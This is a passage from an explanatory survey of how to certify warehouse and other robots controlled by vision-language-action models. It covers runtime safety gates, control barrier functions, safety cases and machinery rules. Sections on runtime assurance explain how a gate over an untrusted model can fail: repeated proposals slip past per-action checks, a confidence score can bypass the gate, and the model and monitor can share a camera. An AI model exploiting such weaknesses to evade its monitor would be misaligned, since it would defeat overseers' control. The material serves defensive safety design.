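The switching rule is the difficult part. If the monitor waits until the robot is about to hit someone, the fallback may not have enough room to brake. Engineers therefore work out in advance which states the fallback can always recover from. At each step, the monitor predicts where the VLA's command would take the robot. If the fallback could still recover from there, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once. It hands control back only when the robot is well inside the set of recoverable states, so that control does not keep switching back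 and forth.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They first simulated 4,000 runs with the same equations of motion they had used to calculate the recoverable region. In each run, they reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 98 centimetres of its path in every run.

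Then they injected faults on the physical robot. With the same one-step lookahead, it ended up as much as 11 metres off the path. Looking half a second ahead kept it within the limit when it had one fallback, but not always when it could switch between two. Only a lookahead of three quarters of a second kept it within the limit in every configuration. The proof was correct for the equations, but they left out effects such as slipping wheels. A company that certifies a fallback therefore has to show, with tests on the real machine, that its model of the robot is accurate enough.

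The monitor and fallback also have to keep working if the VLA's computer fails. Neural networks usually run on Linux and graphics processors, where response times vary and attackers have a lot of code to exploit. Nesti and colleagues divided one computer into two isolated parts. One ran the network, and the other ran the sensors, motors, monitor and fallback under an operating system with predictable timing. If the network crashes or responds too late, the fallback takes over. They tried the design on a rover and on a pendulum that falls over unless constantly balanced.

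### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex takes all control away from the VLA, even if a slightly slower movement would have been safe. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They then allow only commands u that satisfy

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

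Here ḣ is how fast h would change under the command, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero, most simply a constant times h. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving straight towards a worker who is standing still. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a formula for the distance it needs to stop:

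stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2b) + m

The speed v is 1.2 metres per second, the delay τ before the brakes act is 0.25 seconds, the braking deceleration b is 1.6 m/s² and the extra margin m is 0.2 metres. The robot needs 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 metres to stop with that margin.

Let h be the distance to the worker minus this stopping distance. If the robot accelerates at a rate a, the distance to the worker shrinks at the rate v, while the stopping distance grows at the rate a(τ + v/b). Putting both into the inequality and solving for a gives

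a ≤ (αh − v) / (τ + v/b)

With α set to 1 per second, the limits at 1.2 metres per second are:

| Distance to the worker | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 m | 1.5 m | 0.3 m/s² |
| 2.15 m | 1.2 m | 0 (hold the speed) |
| 1.55 m | 0.6 m | −0.6 m/s² |
| 0.95 m | 0 | −1.2 m/s² |

If the VLA commands the robot to speed up at 1.55 metres, the filter makes it brake at 0.6 m/s² instead, the closest command that the inequality allows. If the VLA is already commanding it to brake at 0.8 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

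Braking in the last row must reach 1.2 m/s², and the brakes can deliver 1.6 m/s². Without that reserve, h would be useless, because no safe command would remain at the edge of the safe region. Checking this is easy for one wheeled base moving in a straight line. For complicated machines with limited motors, Jäger and colleagues consider finding a valid h an open problem. They add that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

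### What happens when a filter corrects a VLA

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put such a filter around π0.5, a widely used VLA. Their program uses depth sensors to build a three-dimensional map of occupied space. It then applies the inequality at many points on the arm and on whatever the gripper is holding, and looks for the joint movements closest to those the VLA commanded. In 1,600 simulated episodes among obstacles, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the share in which the VLA also completed the task from 18.3% to 52.1%.

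The filter fell short of 100% despite its proof because the proof assumes that the map contains every obstacle, that a held object does not slip far in the gripper, and that the arm moves as commanded. Each assumption sometimes failed, even in a simulator with noiseless sensors. The filter gave no protection against obstacles that the sensors never detected.

A filter can also make the robot worse at its job. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, gave a real arm two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle in the way each time. They ran each combination of task, model and method 20 times. Both of the VLAs they tested hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in none with one. But with the filter, π0.5 completed only 1 run in 20 on each task, and GR00T N1.5 completed 8. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that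 were missing from the demonstrations, and the VLA could not continue the task from there.

Retraining on demonstrations that included different routes to the goal raised safe success to between 65% and 90%. The filter was still needed, because with it off, the retrained π0.5 collided in 20% to 35% of runs on the sponge task and in 50% to 65% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. The warehouse company can therefore leave the VLA's training out of its safety case, but it needs to account for that training in its business case.

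### Storing the right answers

Sometimes engineers already know the correct output for every input, and a network only has to reproduce those outputs in less memory. For ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, developers calculated the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions and speeds and stored the results in a table. The table needs at least 4 gigabytes, but a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes.

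*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests a way around this on simplified, open-source versions of the system. A team at the German Aerospace Center trained small networks to imitate the table, then checked them against every entry in it. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the correct answer in a smaller table, the safety net. In operation, the program checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no answer there.

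| | Turning left or right | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs that the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |

The combination is correct for every entry. A worse network would only need a larger safety net, so training quality affects how much memory the system needs but not its safety.

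The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft fly between those points, and the program rounds to the nearest one. The full ACAS X specifications would also produce far larger tables. The main obstacle for the warehouse robot is that no such table exists, because nobody has calculated the correct movement for every camera image and every instruction. If the company had that table, it would have little need for a VLA.

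### A small network with the last word

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a system that splits the controller in two and does not use a table of right answers. A foundation model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A tiny network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from those numbers and the readings of a safety sensor. In the indoor tests, the sensor was a laser scanner that measured 11 distances, and the robot could turn left, turn right or drive forward.

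The tiny network is small enough to verify. A requirement might be that it never outputs "forward" when the distance straight ahead is below some limit. The verification program checks this for every possible list of numbers from the foundation model, so it holds even if the model's interpretation of the scene is completely wrong. In the version built on a VLA, the program certified 91.2% of the possible inputs in about 45 minutes. The proof is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of those inputs were certified wrongly. For the other inputs, a conventional shield checks each action while the robot is moving and replaces unsafe ones.

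| | Reached the goal, shield off | Collisions, shield off | Reached the goal, shield on | Collisions, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA version, simulated | 80.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Real robot, 18 runs | 61.1% | 27.8% | 61.1% | 0% |

On the real robot, the shield prevented about five collisions in 18 runs but did not help the robot reach its goal more often. It seems to have replaced crashes with runs that ended short of the goal, as a safety layer should. Eighteen runs are far too few to show that collisions are rare.

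FEARL would suit the warehouse robot's wheels better than its arms. A network with 64 units can easily choose among three actions, but two arms that grip, lift and pass totes need continuous commands for a dozen or more joints. A network that could handle those commands well might be too large to verify.

### When the guarantee does not depend on the model

All these designs are meant to guarantee that the robot stays safe whatever the VLA does. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this guarantee holds and found that a common way of building the safety layer breaks it.

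Suppose a gate tests each action that the VLA proposes, and wrongly admits a bad action 5% of the time. That looks like a 5% risk. But many VLAs start from random numbers, so if the gate rejects one motion, the VLA can easily generate another. If every proposal is bad and the errors are independent, the probability that the gate admits at least one of k proposals is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This is 0.40 after ten tries and 0.92 after fifty. Repeated tries are enough to create this risk, even if the VLA is not malicious and has no information about the gate. Retrying adds no risk if the gate gives the same result every time, whether right or wrong. In the worst case, the probabilities add up, and a bad action becomes certain after twenty tries.

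The remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Before considering any proposal, the gate calculates from its sensor data which actions are safe, for example "any speed up to 0.4 metres per second". The gate fails only if this set contains an unsafe action. If the probability of that is 5%, it remains 5% after fifty proposals, because the gate compares all fifty with the same set. Wan and colleagues proved that limiting this probability is both necessary and sufficient to limit the risk from every possible model. Even an adversary with perfect information about the robot and its surroundings cannot raise the risk of a bad action above 5%. If the gate only tests actions one by one, no such limit holds for every possible model. Control barrier functions already certify a set, since their inequality defines which commands are allowed, but the set is reliable only if the robot's information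 about its position and surroundings is correct.

The guarantee also needs a no-bypass condition. The gate may pass a proposal to the motors only if the proposal is in the certified set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The VLA must have no other route to the motors and no influence over the set. A gate that skips the check whenever the VLA outputs a high confidence score gives no protection, because a bad model could always output one. On the warehouse robot, a gripper with its own connection to the VLA would be a bypass. The proof covers one gate, so a company that built separate gates for the wheels and the arms would have to redo the calculation.

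Under these conditions, the probability of an accident over T decisions is at most

ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

where ᾱ is the probability that the certified set contains a bad action at a given decision, and η is the remaining risk that the fallback or the design calculations are wrong. The VLA does not appear in the formula, so in principle the company could replace it without a new safety argument.

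### A hidden worker and an empty aisle

Such a gate also has to be useful, and Wan and colleagues proved a limit on that too. Imagine that the robot wants to drive quickly past the end of a rack. In one case the aisle behind the rack is empty and driving fast is fine. In the other a worker is standing there, hidden from every sensor. Let ᾱ be the probability that the gate wrongly allows fast driving when the worker is there, and β the probability that it withholds fast driving when the aisle is empty. Then

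ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

If the two cases look identical to the gate, δ is 0. The gate then receives the same readings in both cases, so it has to allow fast driving equally often in both, whatever software it runs. If it wrongly admits fast driving at most 0.1% of the time, it has to withhold it at least 99.9% of the time when it would be useful. A sensor that partly distinguishes the cases lowers this minimum in proportion to δ. With δ = 0.9, the minimum is 9.9%.

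The robot can still pass a rack without stopping if the company fences off the aisle so that nobody can be there, or if the robot chooses an action that is safe whether or not someone is there, such as driving slowly. Suppose the hidden worker could step out 1 metre ahead and walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. With the brakes from the earlier example, the robot would have to pass the corner at about 0.3 metres per second instead of 1.2. If neither option is available, the fallback has to take over.

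### Ten decisions a second

A gate that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk, the sum in the formula is 36, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Even a risk of one in a million per decision adds up to 3.6% per hour. To reach 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for hazardous failures of aeroplanes, each decision could carry a risk of only about 3 × 10⁻¹², and no camera comes with evidence to support a figure that low.

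The sum is a worst case because it assumes every moment is as dangerous as the worst one and ignores that wrong decisions tend to come in runs. If the robot has misjudged a worker's position, it will probably make the same mistake in the next ten decisions, but this is one error, not ten.

Wan and colleagues use this. They would have engineers guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − Γ, the true state of the robot's surroundings stays within the robot's estimated range throughout the hour. The gate then allows only actions that are safe everywhere in that range, and it calculates them by a fixed procedure with no random sampling. The hourly risk is then at most Γ + η, however many decisions the gate makes.

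That is a much better option, but someone still has to show that Γ is tiny, which is easy to get wrong. If engineers estimate 13 independent quantities with 95% confidence each, the chance that all 13 are right is only 51%. The guarantee also has to hold however the VLA moves the robot, so statistics from one model's normal behaviour are not enough.

### When the monitor and the model share a camera

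Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* raises an obvious problem with all of this. If a pallet blocks the camera that both the VLA and the safety layer use, the safety layer may simply confirm the VLA's mistake. Or describes how this could happen in a warehouse aisle. A pallet or an outdated map makes the way ahead look clear. The VLA proposes a shortcut, the instruction is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. Nothing in the system reports an error. (Or heads a company, STATE16, and wrote the review under its name.)

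In aviation terms this is a common cause, so it is wrong to multiply the two failure probabilities. Stanford Law School suggests three remedies: more sensors, more caution when something blocks the view, and physical restrictions on the workspace. Wilkinson and colleagues used more sensors, placing two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around one arm, but they still list hidden obstacles as a limit of their system.

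The supposedly simple safety layer in their experiment also depended on a learned component that nobody had certified. The arm has to touch the things it picks up, so the filter must not treat them as obstacles. The program found them with YOLO, a neural network that detects objects, and cleared the boxes around them from the map. If a worker's hand were inside such a box, it would presumably disappear from the map too. Huang and colleagues also used an uncertified neural network to find the obstacle that the filter was supposed to avoid.

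The approach can still work, but most of what has to be certified is now the evidence that the robot detects people reliably. The inequality itself takes only a few lines of code. If a neural network does the detecting, learning assurance is needed again, though for a narrower task. Whether something is within 2 metres has a right answer, as the position of a runway does, and a laser scanner can often determine it without any learning.

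### Harms that a distance cannot measure

A household robot could gently hand a hot pan to a child without hitting anyone or exceeding its joint limits, and a filter that measures distances would detect nothing wrong. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that FEARL has this limit. They give the example of a glass cup, which a robot should not put down near the edge of a table, but a laser scanner cannot identify the object as a glass.

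Some researchers are trying to build filters for such cases. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions work by Brunke and colleagues, who used control barrier functions to enforce constraints that depend on what an object is. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a single learned filter that accepts constraints in ordinary language. It also tests eleven vision-language models as judges of whether a robot has failed.

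These filters may well prevent accidents, but they undermine the argument for this view, which leaves the VLA uncertified because something simple is supposed to check it. If another foundation model does the checking, the company has to certify that model instead, with the same difficulties, and the two models may share blind spots if their developers trained them on similar data. The filters also can't enforce a constraint that nobody has thought of.

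A more modest answer is to define harms by things that can be measured, wherever possible. A temperature sensor in the gripper could prevent the robot from handing over anything above 50 °C. In the warehouse, a tag on each tote could give its weight and contents, and the gate could block the robot from lifting heavy totes above waist height when someone is near. Each of these rules is easy to certify, and they work in a warehouse because people can be hurt there in a limited number of ways, mostly by heavy moving objects. There are many more ways to be hurt in a household, so a safety layer made of such rules would always be missing some.

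### When stopping is not safe

Every gate needs a safe fallback for when it rejects the VLA's command. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a typical sequence. The robot first tries to stop. If that fails, it reverses to the last position where it had a safe action, then replans with more options, and finally asks a human operator to take over. The design assumes that engineers have verified the stop in advance for every state in which the robot is meant to operate.

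For a wheeled robot, it is usually reasonable to assume that stopping is safe, although there are exceptions. A robot that freezes while pressing someone against a shelf keeps pressing, and one that stops in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out. An arm that loses power may drop its load unless its brakes engage automatically.

The assumption fails for a legged robot, which needs constant effort to stay standing. If the power goes off, it falls over, possibly onto a person. Its fallback has to keep it balanced until it has lowered itself to the ground, which requires working motors, working sensors and a charged battery. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air either, so they carry backup systems for the functions that keep them flying. A maker of legged robots could do the same, with a reserve battery and a separate, verified controller that only sits the robot down. The maker would also have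 to show that the robot can sit down safely from any position the VLA might put it in, including halfway up a flight of stairs with a tote in its arms.

Even when stopping is safe, a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* therefore asks developers to report how often the fallback takes over alongside the collision rate. Frequent stops can also undermine safety, because workers will look for a way to switch the gate off if the warehouse robots stop every few minutes for no visible reason.

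## The third view: argue the whole system's safety in an assurance case

Verifying the gate's code doesn't help if workers switch the gate off. The safety of the warehouse also depends on the brakes, the floor, the staff's training, the contents of the totes and the way the VLA handles them. Supporters of a third view want the company to cover all of this in an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when it is about safety. The case starts with the claim that the robots are safe enough for this warehouse and supports it with smaller claims, which are backed by test reports, inspection records and other evidence. An independent assessor then looks for flaws in the argument.

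Fixed objectives like those in DO-178C suit technologies that have been in use for decades, long enough for a committee to learn what goes wrong, but VLAs are too new for that. In an introduction to assurance cases for SRI, a research institute in California, Rushby argues that a case can fit a particular system more closely than a guideline can, and can adapt faster to new techniques. A company that cannot get meaningful code coverage from a neural network can propose other evidence and explain why it is good enough. The drawback is that someone has to judge the explanation. Checking DO-178C's 71 objectives takes judgement too, but everyone knows in advance what the objectives are.

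### Who writes safety cases

Aircraft makers normally get their software approved by showing the authority that they have met the objectives of DO-178C, rather than by presenting a safety case. Safety cases come mainly from British practice in defence, nuclear power, railways and air traffic control. Britain's offshore oil industry had to adopt them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

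Assurance cases have since spread. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that regulators increasingly require them for medical devices.

### The parts of an argument

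Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. GSN represents the argument as a tree, with a different shape for each kind of part. The last column of the table contains an example argument for a small claim about the warehouse robot's brakes.

| Part | What it is | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim (GSN calls it a goal) | A statement that is either true or false | Rectangle | The robot stops before it touches a worker standing in its way |
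| Strategy | The reasoning that connects a claim to whatever supports it | Parallelogram | It detects the worker from 2 metres away and needs less than 1 metre to stop |
| Context | Information that fixes what the claim means or where it applies | Rounded rectangle | Speeds up to 1.2 metres per second, in this warehouse |
| Assumption | Something the argument relies on without supporting it | Ellipse | The floor is dry |
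| Evidence (GSN calls it a solution) | Known facts at the bottom of the tree | Circle | Records of 200 braking tests with a full load |

A solid arrowhead points from a claim to its support, and a hollow one points to context or an assumption. A small diamond under a claim means its support is still missing.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. It can concern the claim itself (last week a robot bumped into someone), the evidence (the testers had just fitted new brakes) or the reasoning that connects them (tests on a dry floor prove little about the wet floor by the loading dock). The company can respond by adding evidence, changing the design or narrowing the claim, such as by keeping the robots away from the loading dock.

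### The argument implicit in DO-178C

DO-178C does not set out an argument that meeting its objectives makes software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed one from the standard's text in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA.

At Level D, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two smaller claims support it: the software requirements faithfully refine the system's requirements, and the finished program satisfies them. Holloway and Graydon put the objectives about process into a separate confidence argument, which covers whether planning, checks on testing, version control and quality assurance give good reason to believe the main argument. Everything Level A adds to Level B belongs to this confidence argument. That fits Rushby's explanation of the levels, in which more evidence makes it more likely that the program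 is free of dangerous mistakes.

The main argument's conclusion is partly about safety, but its premises are only about correctness. Holloway and Graydon consider this step sound for aircraft because a separate safety process is supposed to have already put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. The step fails for the warehouse robot because nobody wrote requirements for most of what the VLA does.

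They also found that neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why many of the objectives are sufficient. The committee broadly agreed that nearly all of them were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective applies at one level and not at another. That makes the guidance hard to adapt to a new technology. Without a record of what MC/DC contributes to safety, for example, nobody can work out what a neural network would need in its place.

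### Three properties instead of 71 objectives

Holloway and Graydon concluded that an approval method based entirely on arguments was probably feasible, and their work fed into one. The FAA had invited specialists to condense the objectives for software, hardware and systems into a small set, and presented the result, the Overarching Properties, in September 2016. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, explain the three properties:

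- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people concerned need. Those needs include whatever the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
- Correctness: the product does what the description specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

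For the ground spoilers, intent means that the rule for deploying them is right, correctness means that the code follows the rule, and innocuity means that no leftover code could do harm. The applicant chooses how to show all three, with more rigour at higher assurance levels.

The working group first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed weaknesses in that approach, so the group published the properties alone, then released a guide in 2022 to arguing that a product has them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance without further refinement.

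Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, and point to projects that have used the properties. In one, a neural network monitored the health of an aircraft battery. The engineers could not fully establish intent or correctness, because of doubts about how well the data represented real use. They did establish innocuity, so an authority would know that the network is harmless, but not that it works. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) applied the properties to three other learned systems and found some common ground, but different strategies for each technology and use. These differences support a flexible method, but they also mean that an authority can reuse less of its work from one approval to the next.

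### A neural network at Level A

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the properties to a much harder case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Their study, which the FAA sponsored and GE Aerospace led, concerns a hypothetical system that steers an aeroplane along the runway centreline after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated. A failure could be catastrophic, so they assumed Level A.

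Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit. In each unit, a filter rejects images that are too unlike the training data, and a neural network estimates the aeroplane's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is rolling. The flight management system compares the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The network is an existing research model trained on about 179,000 images of one runway in a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. Its squared error was four to six times as large on night-time test images as on morning, afternoon or overcast images.

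For each property, Paul and colleagues wrote an argument that rests on a few premises, roughly as follows:

| Property | What the engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The development data suits the expected conditions and contains no wrong or malicious samples. The network operates only within its intended scope. |
| Correctness | The training process and the data for the final checks are adequate. The trained network and the version installed on the aircraft both meet the requirements. |
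| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component. Requirements on the component, or on the systems that use its output, mitigate each one. |

Innocuity was the difficult property, because engineers cannot divide a neural network into required and unrequired parts. Paul and colleagues therefore start from the possible harm. They argue that if engineers have found and dealt with every way the component could contribute to an accident, then no part of it can cause one, whatever that part does.

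One of those ways is an ordinary mistake, in which the network misjudges a normal image it has not seen before. No requirement on the network can rule this out, so the paper places one on the flight management system, which must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. The paper offers this rule only as a simple illustration. If the three networks learned from similar data, they could all make the same mistake at night, and the system would announce nothing because they agreed. The rule also relies on a pilot to respond, because an announcement does not steer the aeroplane.

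Paul and colleagues acknowledge larger gaps. The innocuity argument needs a complete list of failure conditions, and they concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove. They leave open how to define an abnormal image, how to test whether the data represents complicated conditions, and how to detect the network's failures during operation. They also do not know how to estimate the probability of those failures, which engineers need to finish the fault tree for a catastrophic failure condition. The study therefore provides the structure of a Level A argument but not the evidence for it.

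### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives companies a ready-made structure for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe within a particular system. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a GSN template that developers fill in with their own evidence. Much of this evidence is the same as in EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS also requires developers to explain why it is enough.

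UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the complete product, including its maintenance and possible misuse, but does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. The case has to cover long lists of topics, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward one. An independent assessor has to review the case, and once the product is in use, the company has to track measurements that would reveal a false assumption.

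### Instructions that a vehicle should refuse

Both documents predate VLAs. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods, including AMLAS, do not address the new hazards of letting people instruct a vehicle in ordinary language. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, or to speed up at a yellow light. The paper's method, RAISE, adds two templates for these hazards.

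It begins with the car industry's usual hazard analysis. Engineers list the system's functions and the situations it will meet, then ask what would happen if each function failed in each situation. They rate the results by severity, likelihood and how well someone could control them. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", instructions the car should follow, each listed with its expected outcome. They need both lists because the same instruction can be harmless on an empty road and deadly at an intersection.

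In the reject-instruction pattern, the main claim is that the car refuses dangerous instructions. Smaller claims cover particular situations, such as an intersection, and each needs its own evidence. The accept-instruction pattern has the same structure, but its main claim is that the car accepts instructions that are safe to follow. A car could satisfy the first pattern by refusing every instruction, so it must also satisfy the second to be useful.

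They tried the method on SimLingo, a driving VLA whose only sensor is a camera. Their analysis lists five functions, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. The top claim of the finished case is that SimLingo is safe enough to use.

But the case's stated context limits it to SimLingo in CARLA, a driving simulator. Pedestrians and other vehicles behave randomly there, unlike real ones. One reason the case gives for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which are part of the simulator's scoring and don't apply on real roads. Yu and colleagues also leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for later work. The patterns are a sensible way to organise evidence about instructions, but so far nobody has used them with evidence from real roads.

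### A short safety case for the warehouse

For the warehouse fleet, the top claim might be that the robots' risk of seriously injuring someone is below an agreed limit. The context would specify the building, one frozen version of the VLA, a top speed of 1.2 metres per second and totes of up to 12 kilograms. One assumption might be that only trained adults enter the aisles. The strategy would be to argue separately about each way a robot could hurt someone, and about whether the company has found them all.

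| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The list of hazards leaves out nothing serious | Hazard analysis, review by warehouse staff, reports of near misses | An accident of a kind that nobody listed |
| 2. No robot drives or swings an arm into a person hard enough to injure them | Verified gate software, braking tests, detection tests with people who are crouching or half hidden | A pallet blocks a camera that the gate and the VLA share |
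| 3. No robot drops a tote on anyone or leaves one where it could fall | Trials of the VLA in simulation and in a closed aisle | The trials did not include the arrangement of totes that causes the accident |
| 4. The robots refuse dangerous instructions and follow safe ones | Trials with many wordings, speakers and situations | An innocent request that is dangerous because of where someone is standing |
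| 5. People can stop a robot, and do not disable its gate | Tests of the stop buttons, training records, a log of how often the fallback takes over | Workers tape over a sensor because the robots stop too often |

Claim 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a robot puts a tote on a shelf 2 metres up, with a third of its base over the edge. Nobody is near and the arm is moving slowly, so the gate does not intervene, leaving only the VLA's training to prevent the unsafe placement. An hour later a passing cart shakes the shelf, and the 12-kilogram tote falls and hits a worker at about 6 metres per second.

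The company can support claim 2 with a proof about the gate and measurements of the brakes and sensors, but for claim 3 it has only trials of a learned policy. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on robots that handle objects over many steps, and separates formal guarantees from statistical support and from experiments that are merely encouraging. It finds limited evidence for methods that make the policy itself safer, and weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of physical contact. It also warns that a robot can appear competent at each step while an early error grows into a later accident, as with the tote.

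Once the company sees this, it can change the warehouse so that the argument no longer depends on the VLA. Raised edges on the shelves would help, as would a gate that keeps heavy totes below waist height even when nobody is near. Such changes are much cheaper before the company buys the shelves. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, discussed what they expect from autonomous robots. The evidence they wanted included a safety case from the early stages of design, with a comparison of several design options. They also wanted explicit assumptions, coverage of fallback modes, proof that operators can intervene, and tests showing that the AI and the safety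 system are independent, which the warehouse robot would fail because of the shared camera in claim 2.

An assessor would learn more from the list of defeaters than from a percentage for the company's confidence in the whole case. Suppose the company estimates that it is 95% confident in each of the five claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The 95% is also a guess. NASA (2016) examined more elaborate methods for this kind of calculation and found that they can produce implausible results.

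### Paper safety

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the verdict of Charles Haddon-Cave's official review that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "missed the key dangers". Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as a document to complete. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the accident as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees put their effort into elaborate safety arguments and neglect the work that would make the system safe.

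Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she is especially concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. A team whose job is to show that the warehouse robots are safe might run thousands of trials in tidy aisles and stop when the results look good. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Hobbs points to research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

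Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject objections that rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion of a *New York Times* article, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the FAA's company-employed Designated Engineering Representatives would not suffer from the same bias. The question is fair, but a fixed standard limits what a biased person can leave out. An applicant at Level A cannot skip MC/DC to avoid unfavorable results, whereas the author of a safety case chooses both the claims and the evidence.

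Another problem is that safety cases have relied on much the same conditions as certification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that traditional cases assume clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities and failures only after training. Sometimes the best available claim is comparative, such as that the robots injure fewer people than carts and forklifts did. That claim is easier to support than one about absolute safety, but it needs good accident records for both, and the robots could still be dangerous if the carts and forklifts were.

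Assurance 2.0, developed by Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, is meant to make safety cases harder to abuse. Authors have to search for doubts about their argument, called defeaters, and record and answer them in the case itself, where an assessor can see them. (GSN originally had no shape for doubts.) The reasoning should also be strict enough that the top claim follows if the evidence is sound. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the method's "theories", reusable pieces of argument that experts can examine in advance. It also translates cases into logic so that a program can look for contradictions. One check is whether the claims and the evidence concern the same object in the same environment. This could catch a company that supports a claim about its warehouse with results from a simulator, but it could not reveal that the testers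 had swept the floor before every braking test.

Someone outside the team has to find that out. Appointing an independent adviser is not enough, since the Nimrod's safety case had one and the review criticised that adviser too. The warehouse company could pay its assessors to find defeaters and give them the failed trials as well as the successful ones. The assessors should also decide what people say to the robots during the trials and how full the shelves are, because the company would probably choose situations it had already trained the VLA for.

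## The fourth view: certify the robot's application under machinery rules

Factories have used robots for decades under machinery rules that require neither a safety case nor anything like a type certificate. Supporters of a fourth view think those rules are good enough for robots with foundation models too. An engineer assesses the robot where it will work, with the gripper, load and task it will have. If it could hurt someone, the engineer limits its force or speed, or adds equipment that stops it in time. That equipment is simple hardware with a known failure rate, so nobody has to examine the VLA.

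A machinery assessment covers one robot doing one kind of job in one place, whereas a company would certify a safety layer around the model once and use it wherever its assumptions hold. The hardware may be the same in both cases.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

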